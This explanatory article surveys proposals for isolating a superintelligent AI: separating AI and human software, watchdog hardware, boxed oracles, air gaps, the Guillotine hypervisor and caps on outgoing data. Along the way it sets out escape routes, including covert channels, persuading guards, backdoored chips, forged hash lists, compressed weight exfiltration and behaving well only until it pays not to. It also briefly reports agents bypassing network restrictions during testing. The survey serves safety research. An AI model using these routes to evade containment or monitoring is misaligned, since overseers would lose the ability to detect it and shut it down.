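# Separating superintelligent AI from human infrastructure, and whether isolation makes control and shutdown easier

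## What would be separated, and what is the claim?

An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built one, but AI safety researchers study the possibility because, if an ASI's goals differed from those of the people around it, they might be unable to stop it from pursuing them. An ASI would also start out on the same general kind of computers that run hospitals, banks and power grids. Some proposals for controlling it therefore rely on isolation, meaning technical barriers between the AI and the machines, programs and networks that people depend on.

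The most ambitious of these proposals is Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021). Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Erland Wittkotter works at a Las Vegas company called ASI Safety Lab. They want to divide all of computing into an AI part and a human part, which they claim would make several other safeguards easier to build.

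They worry that an ASI could spread. They ask designers to plan for an adversary that can rewrite any program in its compiled form, steal any encryption key, and lodge in anything that stores or processes data, such as graphics chips, routers, cameras, thumb drives, and even old CDs. An AI with those skills could copy itself to another machine before anyone switched off the first one. It could then go unnoticed among billions of ordinary digital operations, as what they call a "Digital Ghost". They say plainly that this is a worst case to plan for, not a forecast. They also assume that the ASI obeys the laws of nature and that human experts could do whatever it does, only far more slowly, perhaps over centuries.

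### Where the barrier goes

People could put a barrier in three different places, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

Confinement puts the barrier around the AI and restricts what it can affect or communicate. The usual tools are the air gap (no network connection between a system and the outside), the one-way link or data diode (hardware that lets data pass in only one direction) and the sandbox (a software environment that runs a program without access to the rest of the machine or network).

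Hardening puts the barrier around human systems to keep an AI out, wherever the AI runs. A typical tool is the allowlist, a list of approved programs or connections with everything else blocked. Hardening and confinement can use the same equipment. An air gap is confinement when it surrounds an AI laboratory's computers and hardening when it surrounds a power station's control room.

Separation keeps the AI's programs, data, traffic and machines technically distinct from those people use, so that anyone inspecting a device or a network can tell which is which. It works like a rule that all vehicles carry number plates, which makes a car without them stand out. Confinement, by contrast, shuts the AI in, and hardening secures each human system against intrusion. In Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's design, a separated ASI goes on working for people, often on their own devices, but inside its own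 software environment and with its own file formats and network protocols. Watchdogs, which are separate pieces of security hardware that the main processor cannot alter or bypass, enforce the separation.

Barrett and Baum (2016), two risk analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, offer the closest thing to standard definitions in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They use "containment" for any measure that limits an AI's effect on the world enough to deny it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough for complete world domination. They use "confinement" for containment measures that are built into the AI system itself and leave the rest of the world mostly unchanged. A metal box that blocks the AI's radio emissions is confinement, because buying the box changes little in the rest of the world.

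By that test, a law requiring new security chips in every computer on Earth is containment in the wider sense rather than confinement, and so are hardening and separation in general. Society takes these measures outside the AI system, and Barrett and Baum deliberately left most measures of that kind out of their model, so the model cannot be applied directly to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's plan. The distinction is also less clear in the case that most worries Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, an ASI that has spread to every device. Barrett and Baum count the hardware an AI runs on as part of the AI system, so little would remain of the "rest of the world".

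Their model does show why anyone bothers with containment. It is a fault tree, a diagram of the conditions that together produce an accident, and six conditions must all hold before an ASI causes a catastrophe:

- superintelligence through self-improvement is possible;
- somebody builds an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not arrive at safe goals by itself;
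- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

If any one of these is missing, there is no catastrophe. Containment that held would therefore protect people even from an ASI with terrible goals, which is attractive to anyone who doubts that developers will get the goals right. The tree gives no probabilities, though. Barrett and Baum also caution that keeping an AI disconnected counts as "confinement" whether or not it makes anyone safer, and some researchers have argued that in certain circumstances connecting it to the world would be safer.

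### From leaking programs to boxed oracles

Computer scientists were trying to confine untrustworthy programs long before anyone proposed confining a superintelligence. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote can be sure it does not pass the data to the program's owner.

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, listed every kind of leak he could think of. The obvious ones include writing the data to a file that the program's owner can open later. More oddly, the program could encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It could also vary its balance of computing and disk use, so that an accomplice program on the same machine could read the message from the changes in the machine's performance. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning that information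 leaks through something not meant to carry it.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would certainly stop the leaks. Lampson named this "total isolation" but judged it "quite impractical", because even reading input or sharing the processor involves the operating system. A workable version instead requires that the program keep no memory from one run to the next, and that any program it calls be either trustworthy or confined too. The customer, rather than the program, determines what goes into the bill and the covert channels. The operating system enforces this, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk activity. If that takes too many resources, the customer can accept a limit on how much leaks. Lampson still doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

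The "AI box" extends this problem to a program that is smarter than the people guarding it. The program would run on a computer sealed off from everything except a narrow channel for text. Leaked data is a smaller worry here than any influence on the outside world that the operators did not intend. The best-known treatment is Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which deals with "Oracle AI", an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties.

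A shorter companion paper, Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, goes through the precautions one by one. Two of them, resetting the oracle after each run and limiting its output to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", closely resemble Lampson's rules. For the physical box, Armstrong trusts crude measures more than sophisticated ones, because an oracle might defeat a very advanced electronic lock but cannot break down a wall without limbs.

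Armstrong makes a modest case for building the box. A good box rules out physical escape, which is useful even if other escape routes remain. Groups with irreconcilable values could also agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in the box and answers accurately, whereas they would never agree on the values of an AI that acts freely. However, the box doesn't stop the oracle from persuading a guard to open it, and role-played "AI-box" experiments suggest that even a human can do this. Armstrong also warns that, even without any trickery, the oracle might become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off.

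In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2012 paper, divides the ways of managing a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it aims at. Boxing is a form of capability control, as are tripwires that shut the system down if it crosses some limit. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the chapter as saying that an AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate.

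Bostrom therefore treats capability control as a short-term measure, according to *Superintelligence 20*'s summary of a later chapter, because at some point people will have to select the AI's motivations. That makes isolation a supplement to alignment, the work of giving AI systems goals that people would endorse. The first of the two guides also warns that a carefully boxed AI may lose out to an unboxed one built by somebody less careful.

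### Six principles

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy start somewhere else. They distrust any safeguard that sits in the AI's own code, since a self-modifying program can rewrite it, and so they put the safeguards into the surroundings: processors, storage, networks. They would even drop the word "control" in favour of "safety", by which they mean an absence of harm that several overlapping measures secure together, none of which has to be perfect. They also expect many ASIs rather than one, each identifiable and each answerable for what it does. Their plan has six principles:

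1. Kill: people can stop every ASI, or a chosen one, and remove it from every device.
2. Protect: people and their property are safe from harm, blackmail and bribery by an ASI.
3. Preserve progress: the services and knowledge that an ASI has produced remain usable after people switch it off.
4. Separate: AI activity and human activity are always easy to tell apart.
5. Detect violations: the rule of law extends to ASIs, and people can find out when one breaks a rule.
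6. Govern: a stable system of rewards and penalties gives ASIs reasons to solve human problems.

The first principle requires a stronger kill switch than the term usually suggests, one that removes an AI's stored code and data as well as stopping it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy insist on this because an AI that has lost power can start again from files on a disk. They add a dead-man switch, which acts when a regular all-clear signal stops arriving, in case nobody is left to press the button or somebody has tampered with it. Removal need not be permanent, since under the third principle ASIs that cooperate could keep backups in "ASI Shelters", special storage that governments would probably run.

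Much of the plan rests on deterrence, the idea that an ASI would obey the law because people could erase it. Barrett and Baum's fault tree treats deterrence as a condition separate from containment, and they report Bostrom's argument that nothing could deter an ASI that already had a decisive strategic advantage. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy concede part of this, accepting that a threat has no effect on software that does not grasp the consequences of its actions, and that deterrence is not enough without a proven ability to carry out the threat. The plan therefore depends on the machinery for erasing an ASI, and on whether separation makes it easier to build.

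### The claim

In a single sentence of their conclusion, they claim that separating the two worlds under Principle 4 makes Principle 1, Principle 3 and the detection of rule violations in Principle 5 "simpler to implement". They do not prove this. The paper contains no experiment, formal model or comparison with a world that lacks separation, and in the references they list their own papers on the kill switch and on the watchdog for programs as unpublished.

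"Simpler" is also a weaker claim than it may look, since separation could make each of these things simpler without being sufficient or even necessary for it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy already regard the technology for killing an ASI as the easiest part of the plan and the preservation of progress as technically solvable, so for those two principles they are promising help with problems they don't consider the hard ones. A sceptic would say that they have underestimated how hard those problems are.

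The argument is also somewhat circular. Separation is meant to help people detect violations, but breaching the separation is one of the violations they must detect. Separation also requires a reliable way to tell one ASI from another, and the design relies on the shelters, which belong to Principle 3, to provide it. The claim can still hold, since parts of a security system often support one another, but any assessment of it has to include the effort of building and policing the separation. If sorting all the world's software is harder than the three tasks it simplifies, separation doesn't make the overall job simpler.

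With that downside included, the sentence contains three claims that evidence could support or weaken. Each compares a world where AI and human computing are separated with today's, where they are mixed.

The claim about detection is that separation would help people find a hidden or rule-breaking AI sooner, more often or with fewer false alarms. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think it is probably impossible to pick out an ASI in today's digital traffic. If devices were sorted into human and AI ones, people could treat any unknown program on a human device as suspect without working out what it does. This advantage disappears if an AI can make its activity pass for human activity, or if enough unsorted devices remain for it to hide on.

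The claim about shutdown is that separation would let people stop and erase an AI more completely, and with less damage to everything else. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want a kill signal that locks out ASIs and the software they have written without the device's owner noticing any difference. Such a selective signal works only if the device can already tell AI software from human software, which the sorting is supposed to make possible. The fair comparison is with blunter methods, such as cutting the power or destroying the machine.

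The third claim is that hospitals, companies and governments could carry on after the shutdown, because what the AI built would run without it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would require every new service to have a basic version that works with the ASI switched off. This claim is less closely tied to separation than the other two, since a service can be clearly labelled as an AI's work and still be indispensable. But if this claim fails, the shutdown claim could fail too, because officials who feared losing the services, or whom an ASI threatened with sabotage, might never use a working kill switch.

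## How would AI and human programs, files and traffic be kept apart?

All three claims depend on a computer being able to tell AI software from human software. Code carries no reliable trace of its author, so Wittkotter and Yampolskiy rely on registration rather than inspection. A protected device runs only the programs on a list, and it runs the AI-written ones in a separate compartment.

### Programs, files, traffic and resources

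The list consists of hash codes. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called the file's hash code. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly make two files with the same code. A device can therefore calculate a program's hash code before each run and check whether the code is on the list. If it is, the program is identical to the one that was listed.

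Human software gets onto the list when its vendor, or someone in an equivalent position, endorses it. An ASI must instead deposit each of its programs in a central repository, which stores the program, makes it searchable and certifies it before anyone uses it. Certified programs never change, so if the ASI improves one, the new version has a new hash code and must go through the repository again. People's devices run these programs only in an "ASI Software Environment", a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) that can access only what the real computer passes to it. From inside this environment, an ASI cannot read the software that people use.

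The same separation applies to files and network traffic. An ASI has to keep its data in its own file formats, so that it cannot hide anything among people's photos and spreadsheets. It also has to communicate through its own ports (the numbered channels that a computer uses for different kinds of traffic) and protocols, so that it cannot hide messages in ordinary web browsing. Independent systems unpredictably track any use of resources, such as computing time, storage and materials, that involves an ASI. Investigators can then work out afterwards whether the ASI took more than its share.

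Wittkotter and Yampolskiy hope that law-abiding ASIs would accept all this out of self-interest, since the separate channels would give them standardised access to computing resources.

The rule about files looks the hardest to follow. An AI that drafts letters or reads X-rays has to open people's files and write new ones that people can open. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy mention "additional rules" against misusing human files during such work but don't specify them. Until someone does, the boundary between AI and human files remains unclear in the most ordinary AI work.

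### Watchdogs and key-safes

Ordinary security software shares a processor and memory with the programs it checks, so an attacker who takes over the operating system can switch it off. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would move the checks into watchdogs on the data bus, the wiring that connects a drive or network card to the processor and memory. No program on the main processor can reroute this wiring. Each watchdog has a small, separate processor that keeps instructions and data on physically separate paths, so data it reads from the computer cannot run on it as a program. An outside server supplies the expected hash code for the watchdog's software, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

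There are four watchdogs:

- The executable watchdog sits between the processor and a drive that holds all programs, scripts and configuration files. It checks their hash codes against a list on a server, of which it keeps a local copy, and refuses to save unlisted code or let it into memory. It also installs software updates, a job it takes over from the operating system.
- The content watchdog handles documents and other user files. Every request to create, read, change or delete one passes through it, which would also expose ransomware. If an unauthorised AI program stores data in a human format, the watchdog reports it.
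- The network watchdog compares traffic with certified patterns, based on data formats that software makers have voluntarily disclosed, and flags or blocks whatever doesn't fit.
- The processor watchdog freezes the main processor for about a millisecond, without warning, and searches the memory for altered programs and for signs that software has secretly used the network, the drive, the camera or the microphone.

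All four send their reports to recorders outside the machine, without alerting the ASI.

The watchdogs depend on messages from servers, especially the hash lists. An ASI that could forge those messages could add its own code to the list. Encryption and digital signatures prevent forgery as long as the keys stay secret, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume that an ASI can steal any key that passes through the main processor. They propose storing the keys in a separate piece of hardware, the key-safe, next to a unit that does all the encrypting and decrypting. The manufacturer builds in the first keys. After that, no key appears in readable form outside the hardware, and programs refer to a key only by its hash code.

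This applies even to public keys, the half of each key pair that today's systems publish so that anyone can check a signature or encrypt a message. Important services would also have many equivalent keys, and each key-safe would store only a few of them. If a device used a key it should not have, that would reveal that somebody had broken into a key-safe.

Key-safes are incompatible by design with TLS, the protocol that secures almost every website, because they hide public keys and TLS depends on published ones. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy call the changes to TLS minimal, but servers and browsers everywhere would have to adopt them. They also concede that an eavesdropper in the middle of a connection who only listened might go unnoticed.

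### A program on its way to a hospital computer

Suppose an ASI writes a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and a hospital pharmacy wants to use it. The example is hypothetical, but the rules above determine most of what happens:

1. The ASI finishes the program inside its own software environment. The processor watchdog there lets it send new code to the repository and to no other server.
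2. The ASI signs the program, so the repository knows which ASI wrote it. The repository records the hash code and certifies the program, perhaps without testing it, since Wittkotter and Yampolskiy make validation optional.
3. The pharmacy orders the program. Before saving it, the executable watchdog on the hospital computer checks that the repository has certified this exact hash code. It also waits for independent confirmation from the AI compartment, which the processor watchdog manages.
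4. A pharmacist opens the program, and the executable watchdog checks the hash code again as the file loads into memory. The file contains embedded identifiers that stop it from running until the processor watchdog strips them out, which it does only inside the AI compartment.
5. The program reads the day's prescriptions and displays its warnings. It saves its working data in AI formats and contacts its server through AI ports, while the content and network watchdogs look for deviations.

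Suppose a rogue AI changes a few instructions so that the program ignores one lethal combination, then tries to get the altered copy onto the same computer. The altered copy has a hash code that the repository has never certified. If it arrives by e-mail, the executable watchdog blocks it from being saved among the programs and reports the attempt to a recorder outside the hospital. If somebody brings it in on a memory stick, the watchdog stops it from being loaded into memory, which must happen before any program can run. An exact copy of the original program would have the same hash code and run normally, but it would do no harm.

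The scheme offers less protection once a program has loaded. A rogue AI that already controlled an approved program might then alter the prescription checker, whose hash code would already have passed. Only the processor watchdog could detect the change, and only if it took one of its millisecond samples at the right time. On an old infusion pump with no watchdogs, nothing in the scheme would stop the altered code.

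### Unchanged is not the same as safe

The lethal omission could also have been in the program from the start. The repository would then certify the program, every hash code would match, and the hospital would run it. A matching hash code shows that a file is the one people approved, not that they were right to approve it. They would be judging the work of a far better programmer than themselves.

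Wittkotter and Yampolskiy suggest that reviewers could examine certified programs without the ASI's knowledge and compare samples of their output with correct results. They also suggest an independent "Consequence Controller" that could switch off software that put lives at risk. These measures should catch a prescription checker that fails often, but they would probably miss one that fails only on a single rare combination, perhaps once a year.

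The repository could also require each program to come with a mathematical proof, which a computer would check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post on AI and codebreaking, says that in that field a machine can verify a proof, but human experts often have to make sure that the theorem was formulated properly. In the pharmacy, a programmer could prove that the software "gives a warning for every combination in this table", but nobody knows how to write "never harms a patient" in a form that a computer can check.

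Most parts of the design resemble security tools already in use. Many organisations run allowlists for their programs. With code signing, a developer signs a program's hash code with a private key, and each device checks the signature with the matching public key. A device that trusts the developer's key will accept signed updates without a new entry for each one, which saves a great deal of work compared with a plain list of hash codes. Secure boot applies the same check while a computer starts up. Built-in firmware verifies the program that loads the operating system, and that program verifies the operating system. Many phones and servers also keep their most important keys in separate chips.

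Two of Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's changes are improvements in theory. A watchdog would keep checking from outside the operating system while the machine runs, whereas secure boot ends once the machine has started and most allowlists depend on the operating system. Putting AI-written software in a separate compartment would also help, even if the sorting were imperfect, because a mistake inside the compartment would do less damage.

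But the design also inherits the weaknesses of the older tools. In 2020, intruders slipped malicious code into an update of Orion, a network-management program from the company SolarWinds. The company signed the update without knowing this, and thousands of customers installed it. A list of hash codes would not have stopped the attack, since SolarWinds would have endorsed the update.

Allowlists also work poorly for programs that run other programs. A web browser is an approved application, but it downloads and runs new code with almost every page. The executable watchdog covers scripts stored on its drive, but a web page's scripts arrive over the network and may never be saved there. Unless the list included the code of every web page and kept up with every edit, an approved browser would still run unlisted code. Programmers also create an unlisted program each time they test a change, so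 their computers would need an exemption, even though everyone else's software originates on those computers.

The border between human and AI software is also less clear than the design requires. A person may write half a program and accept the other half from an AI assistant. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy sort software by whether an ASI generated it, which works for code from the AI compartment but doesn't settle how to classify mixed programs. Sending them all to the AI side would be cautious, but it could leave very little software on the human side.

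### Old machines and new chips

Since an ASI could hide on any device without watchdogs, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want people to retrofit or destroy old equipment, including portable storage. They also want laws that, in an emergency, allow every device without the new hardware to be destroyed. They suggest that a retrofit could be as simple as a special cable or connector, which is plausible for a desktop computer, where a cable runs to the drive. But in most phones and many small devices, the storage is soldered to the circuit board, so there is no cable to replace. For these devices they propose a software version of the processor watchdog, which they admit is less secure.

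Finding the old devices may be harder than converting them. *An open response to Wittkotter and Yampolskiy*, a critique of their separate paper on the kill switch, gives the example of a small solar-powered computer that a farmer set up in a field to count sheep. The farmer has since died, and nobody knows the device exists. It is far too weak to run an ASI, but an ASI could leave a file on it. Powerful computers are fewer and easier to find. A plan that began with data centres and large servers would be much more realistic than one that covered "all devices", although it would give up the completeness that Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want.

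The new hardware has to be trustworthy as well. An ASI might plant a backdoor while helping to design the chips, so Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want open designs that many experts check continuously, on the model of the open processor standard RISC-V. This deals with flaws in the blueprint but doesn't show that a factory built what the blueprint describes, and checking a finished chip in enough detail is slow and can destroy it. *An open response* counts chip factories and the computers that compile operating systems as part of the infrastructure that people would have to secure in advance. Nobody could rely on watchdogs made in factories that an ASI had already entered.

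A thief could also misuse a working key-safe. In the same critique's example, the thief cuts open a stolen device and leaves its key-safe decrypting whatever the ASI feeds it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy protect stored keys with tiny manufacturing variations that make each chip unique. This is a good defence against copying the keys, but the thief doesn't need a copy because the original chip still works. Cancelling the stolen device's keys would limit the damage, provided someone noticed the theft.

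Wittkotter and Yampolskiy report no watchdog prototype that could resolve these doubts, although the key-safe idea did appear in the proceedings of a 2021 workshop on hardware security. A small trial, with watchdogs on the drives of a hundred office computers, would show how much the checks slow the machines down, how often they block legitimate software, and how many exemptions people demand in the first month.

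### If the cryptography fails

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy say the whole plan requires "an unbreakable encryption technology". Key-safes protect keys from theft, but an attacker who found a flaw in the underlying mathematics could work out a key or forge a signature without access to the hardware. Having many equivalent keys wouldn't help if they all relied on the same flawed mathematics.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found such flaws in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies named no algorithms, are keeping their methods secret and see no immediate threat to the public. Both are moving their own systems to newer algorithms by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

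The companies' statement refers to a discovery that the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced on 2 December and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in current use. Whitehouse expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", out of reach of ordinary criminals. This is reassuring for bank customers, but much less so for a design that assumes an adversary more capable than any intelligence agency.

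The findings' effect on the separation design depends on which algorithms they affect. If an attacker could forge the signatures on the hash lists, the executable watchdog would admit any program the attacker had listed. Hiding the public keys might slow such an attack, because attacks on signature schemes usually start from the public key. It would be a weak defense, though, because with ECDSA, one of the most common signature methods, anyone who has a signed message can use it to narrow the public key down to a few candidates.

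*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (July 2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. The attack ran in a few hours, recovered keys and signed messages of the attacker's choice. If such a message were a list of approved programs' hashes, the attacker could approve any program.

A broken hash function would be worse in one respect, because an ASI could prepare two programs with the same hash code, submit the harmless one for certification and deliver the other. The makers of the Flame spyware, discovered in 2012, used a weakness of this kind in an old hash function to make their code look like Microsoft's. The new findings probably don't affect modern hash functions, however. Anthropic and OpenAI state that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which are newer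 algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers as well. One of those standards builds its signatures entirely from hash functions, so a serious flaw in hash functions would have affected it.

If the repository and the list servers used hash-based signatures, the lists would be as hard to forge as the hash codes they contain, and the executable watchdog would no longer depend on the mathematics now in doubt. Secret communication would still need a different method. The main post-quantum standard for exchanging secret keys, ML-KEM, relies on problems about geometric grids called lattices, as does ML-DSA, another signature standard. In the same week as the joint statement, Anthropic published separate research on lattices. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes the company as "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run",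 although the company found no practical way to break them. The newer standards are a better choice than the old algorithms, but nobody can promise that they are unbreakable.

A safer aim is cryptography that people can replace when it fails. Otto reports that the NSA stressed replaceability as much as strength in its advisory, and told organisations to identify equipment that they cannot patch. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) likewise urges organisations to keep pace with a field that is changing faster than they are used to. This advice is especially important for key-safes. If their algorithms are fixed in silicon, one mathematical discovery could force people to retrofit or destroy billions of new chips. Even with replaceable algorithms, the chip must check that a replacement is genuine, normally by verifying a signature, and the signature scheme may be what has failed. Requiring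 two signatures based on unrelated mathematics would reduce this risk, because an attacker would have to break both before the owners replaced either.

The current transition to post-quantum cryptography gives some idea of how long replacement takes. Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026) reports that the NSA told operators of sensitive US networks to remove several older methods, including some that developers widely use to sign software, though the agency did not say that anyone had broken them. The agency also warned that buying equipment without the newer protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement". A US executive order of June 2026 sets a 2031 deadline for moving signatures on the most important systems to the new methods. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large technology companies joined, backs a faster move.

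Software can change much sooner. Whitehouse told reporters that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of Britain's internet traffic, and that devices with automatic updates will get the encryption without their owners doing anything. Watchdogs and key-safes can't spread that way, because somebody has to install a physical part in each machine.

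## How can an AI or a critical system be physically isolated?

Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's watchdogs have not been built, but cruder barriers are already for sale. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the software company Palantir began offering US government agencies a way to run and train NVIDIA's open AI models on air-gapped computers. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts now think air gaps may be essential for testing the most capable models, because OpenAI's agents bypassed ordinary network restrictions.

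### Air gaps, one-way links and shielding

An air gap stops anyone on the internet from logging in to a computer and stops an AI inside from copying itself out over the network. But engineers still have to bring in software updates and take out results, usually on portable drives, which can also carry malicious code. Stuxnet, a sabotage program discovered in 2010, got into the control computers of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, most likely on a USB drive, although those computers had no internet connection. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists access to air-gapped networks among the attacks that the best-protected AI developers have to expect.

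An air gap also slows maintenance. Security fixes arrive late, and an engineer who could have repaired a fault from home has to drive to the site.

A one-way link allows routine transfers without anyone carrying a drive. In a typical data diode, a glass fibre runs from a box that can only emit light to a box that can only detect it. No program on the detecting side, however capable, can send anything back through the fibre, because that box has no hardware for doing so. However, ordinary network protocols require the receiver to confirm what has arrived. Without confirmations, the sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting codes, and still has no way to check whether a file got through.

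The diode's direction depends on what it protects. If it points into an AI laboratory, training data can enter, but the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that largely make up the model) can't leave over that link. If it points out of a power station, engineers elsewhere can monitor the turbines, but nobody can send the turbines commands over that link. An AI that answers questions needs traffic in both directions, so a diode can protect at most one of them.

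Shielding is meant to contain signals that a computer emits unintentionally. A working computer gives off faint radio waves, and its power consumption varies with what it is computing, so a spy with the right equipment may be able to reconstruct some of the data. A metal enclosure, or Faraday cage, blocks the radio waves, and filters smooth out the variations on the power line. The enclosure would also hinder an AI that tried to use its own circuits as a transmitter, one of the covert channels that worry designers of AI boxes. It has to cover the floor and ceiling as well as the walls, and every pipe or cable that passes through it is a possible leak. Shielding is much easier to build into a new data centre than to add to an old one.

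### Sandboxes and hypervisors

Software barriers are cheaper and more convenient. In a common kind of sandbox, the operating system blocks a program's requests for files or connections outside a permitted set. Starting a sandbox takes a fraction of a second, so developers can give every AI agent its own. But the program still uses the same operating system as everything else on the machine, so a single bug in that system may let it out.

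A hypervisor is a smaller program that divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A program that takes over its operating system is still inside its virtual machine. However, ordinary virtual machines share the processor, including its small, fast memories called caches, so a program can sometimes time its own operations to work out what other virtual machines or the hypervisor have been doing.

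*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal from three computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, would remove that sharing by redesigning the hardware along with the hypervisor. The proposed machine has two kinds of processor core. Model cores run only the AI's code, and hypervisor cores run only the supervising software. The hypervisor cores have their own memory, and no wire leads to it from the model cores. The hypervisor cores are wired to the model cores and their memory, so a hypervisor core can freeze a model core, read or change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, or cut its power. It can also stop the model from creating new executable code once the model has loaded, which is meant to prevent the AI from rewriting itself into something more capable.

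The AI can reach the outside world only through what Mickens and colleagues call ports. To get a document from a database, for example, the AI writes a request in memory it shares with a hypervisor core, then signals that core. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if it looks reasonable, contacts the database and puts the answer in the shared memory. The AI never touches the network card. It also needs a port to use the graphics chips that do most of its calculations, so the supervising software can log everything that passes through the ports.

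The control console can move the machine between six levels of isolation:

1. Standard: the AI uses its ports under supervision.
2. Probation: the hypervisor restricts some ports or keeps more detailed logs.
3. Severed: all ports close, but the AI's cores stay on so that investigators can examine its memory.
4. Offline: every core loses power, and switches physically disconnect the power and network cables.
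5. Decapitation: the switches damage the cables, so somebody has to replace them by hand before the AI can run again.
6. Immolation: fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the installation.

Seven administrators oversee these levels. Any three can tighten the isolation, but loosening it takes five. An AI that had won over four administrators still could not get itself released, and the other three could shut it down. A dead-man switch takes the machine offline if the console and the hypervisor cores lose contact, so a loose cable can shut down a service that is working normally.

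The design leaves the hardest judgement, whether the AI is misbehaving, to a detector that Mickens and colleagues assume is trustworthy but don't specify. An AI that behaved well only while it was useful to do so would stay at the standard level during that time, where it can send answers to anyone its ports reach. They accept that Guillotine would make an AI more expensive to run, but they haven't built it and so give no measurements. They also call their discussion speculative, because the AIs it is meant for didn't exist when they wrote it. Still, they have worked out confinement down to the wiring of the processor, which earlier researchers writing about boxed AIs had not done.

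### Caps on outgoing data

An AI that people use has to send out some data. A cap limits how fast the data can leave, preferably using hardware that physically cannot send it faster. A cap is useful because it works without anyone having to judge what the data mean.

Caps rely on AI models being large. A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the time needed to copy the model. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that attackers could compress a model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of ability, cutting a theft from months to days. The table applies this compression range to the example model and adds a 1,000-byte message, about 160 words of English.

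| Outgoing speed | Whole model | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times | 1,000-byte message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 8 millionths of a second |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days | 1.9 days | 8 thousandths of a second |
| 1 kilobit per second | 507 years | 32 years | 5 years | 8 seconds |

A long theft is also easier to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft that lasts *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a thief who needs 185 days has about a 16% chance of finishing unnoticed, while one who needs 12 days has about an 89% chance. Real detection rates would vary with the attacker's behaviour, but the formula shows why compression, which shortens the theft, is so useful to a thief.

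These measures do little to stop an AI from influencing people. Even the slowest connection in the table carries 10.8 million bytes a day, more than twice the text of the Bible. In eight seconds, an AI could send a threat, or a design flaw that an engineer will copy into a product.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tests how much help fits into an even smaller channel. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempted problems in mathematics, science and programming, then asked Opus, a much stronger model, ten yes/no questions about its attempt and revised it. Of the problems that Haiku had failed but stronger models had solved, it solved 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones after receiving these ten bits from Opus.

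Those figures overstate what the ten bits contributed. In a control experiment, Haiku answered its own questions, and much of the improvement remained. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19% alone and 23% with Opus's answers, and on one hard competition set it did slightly better alone. The experiment gives only modest evidence that a few bits can carry much expertise. The argument about influence doesn't depend on that evidence, because a single "yes" can lead somebody to open a valve if they have asked whether they should.

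A tighter cap on an AI's output rate slows theft, but it also limits how many people the AI can serve. Rinberg and colleagues count about 17 bits for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model produces at one step. At 1 kilobit per second, an AI could send about 59 tokens per second, roughly enough for one conversation. At 1 megabit per second, it could serve about a thousand people at once, but theft would take only days or months.

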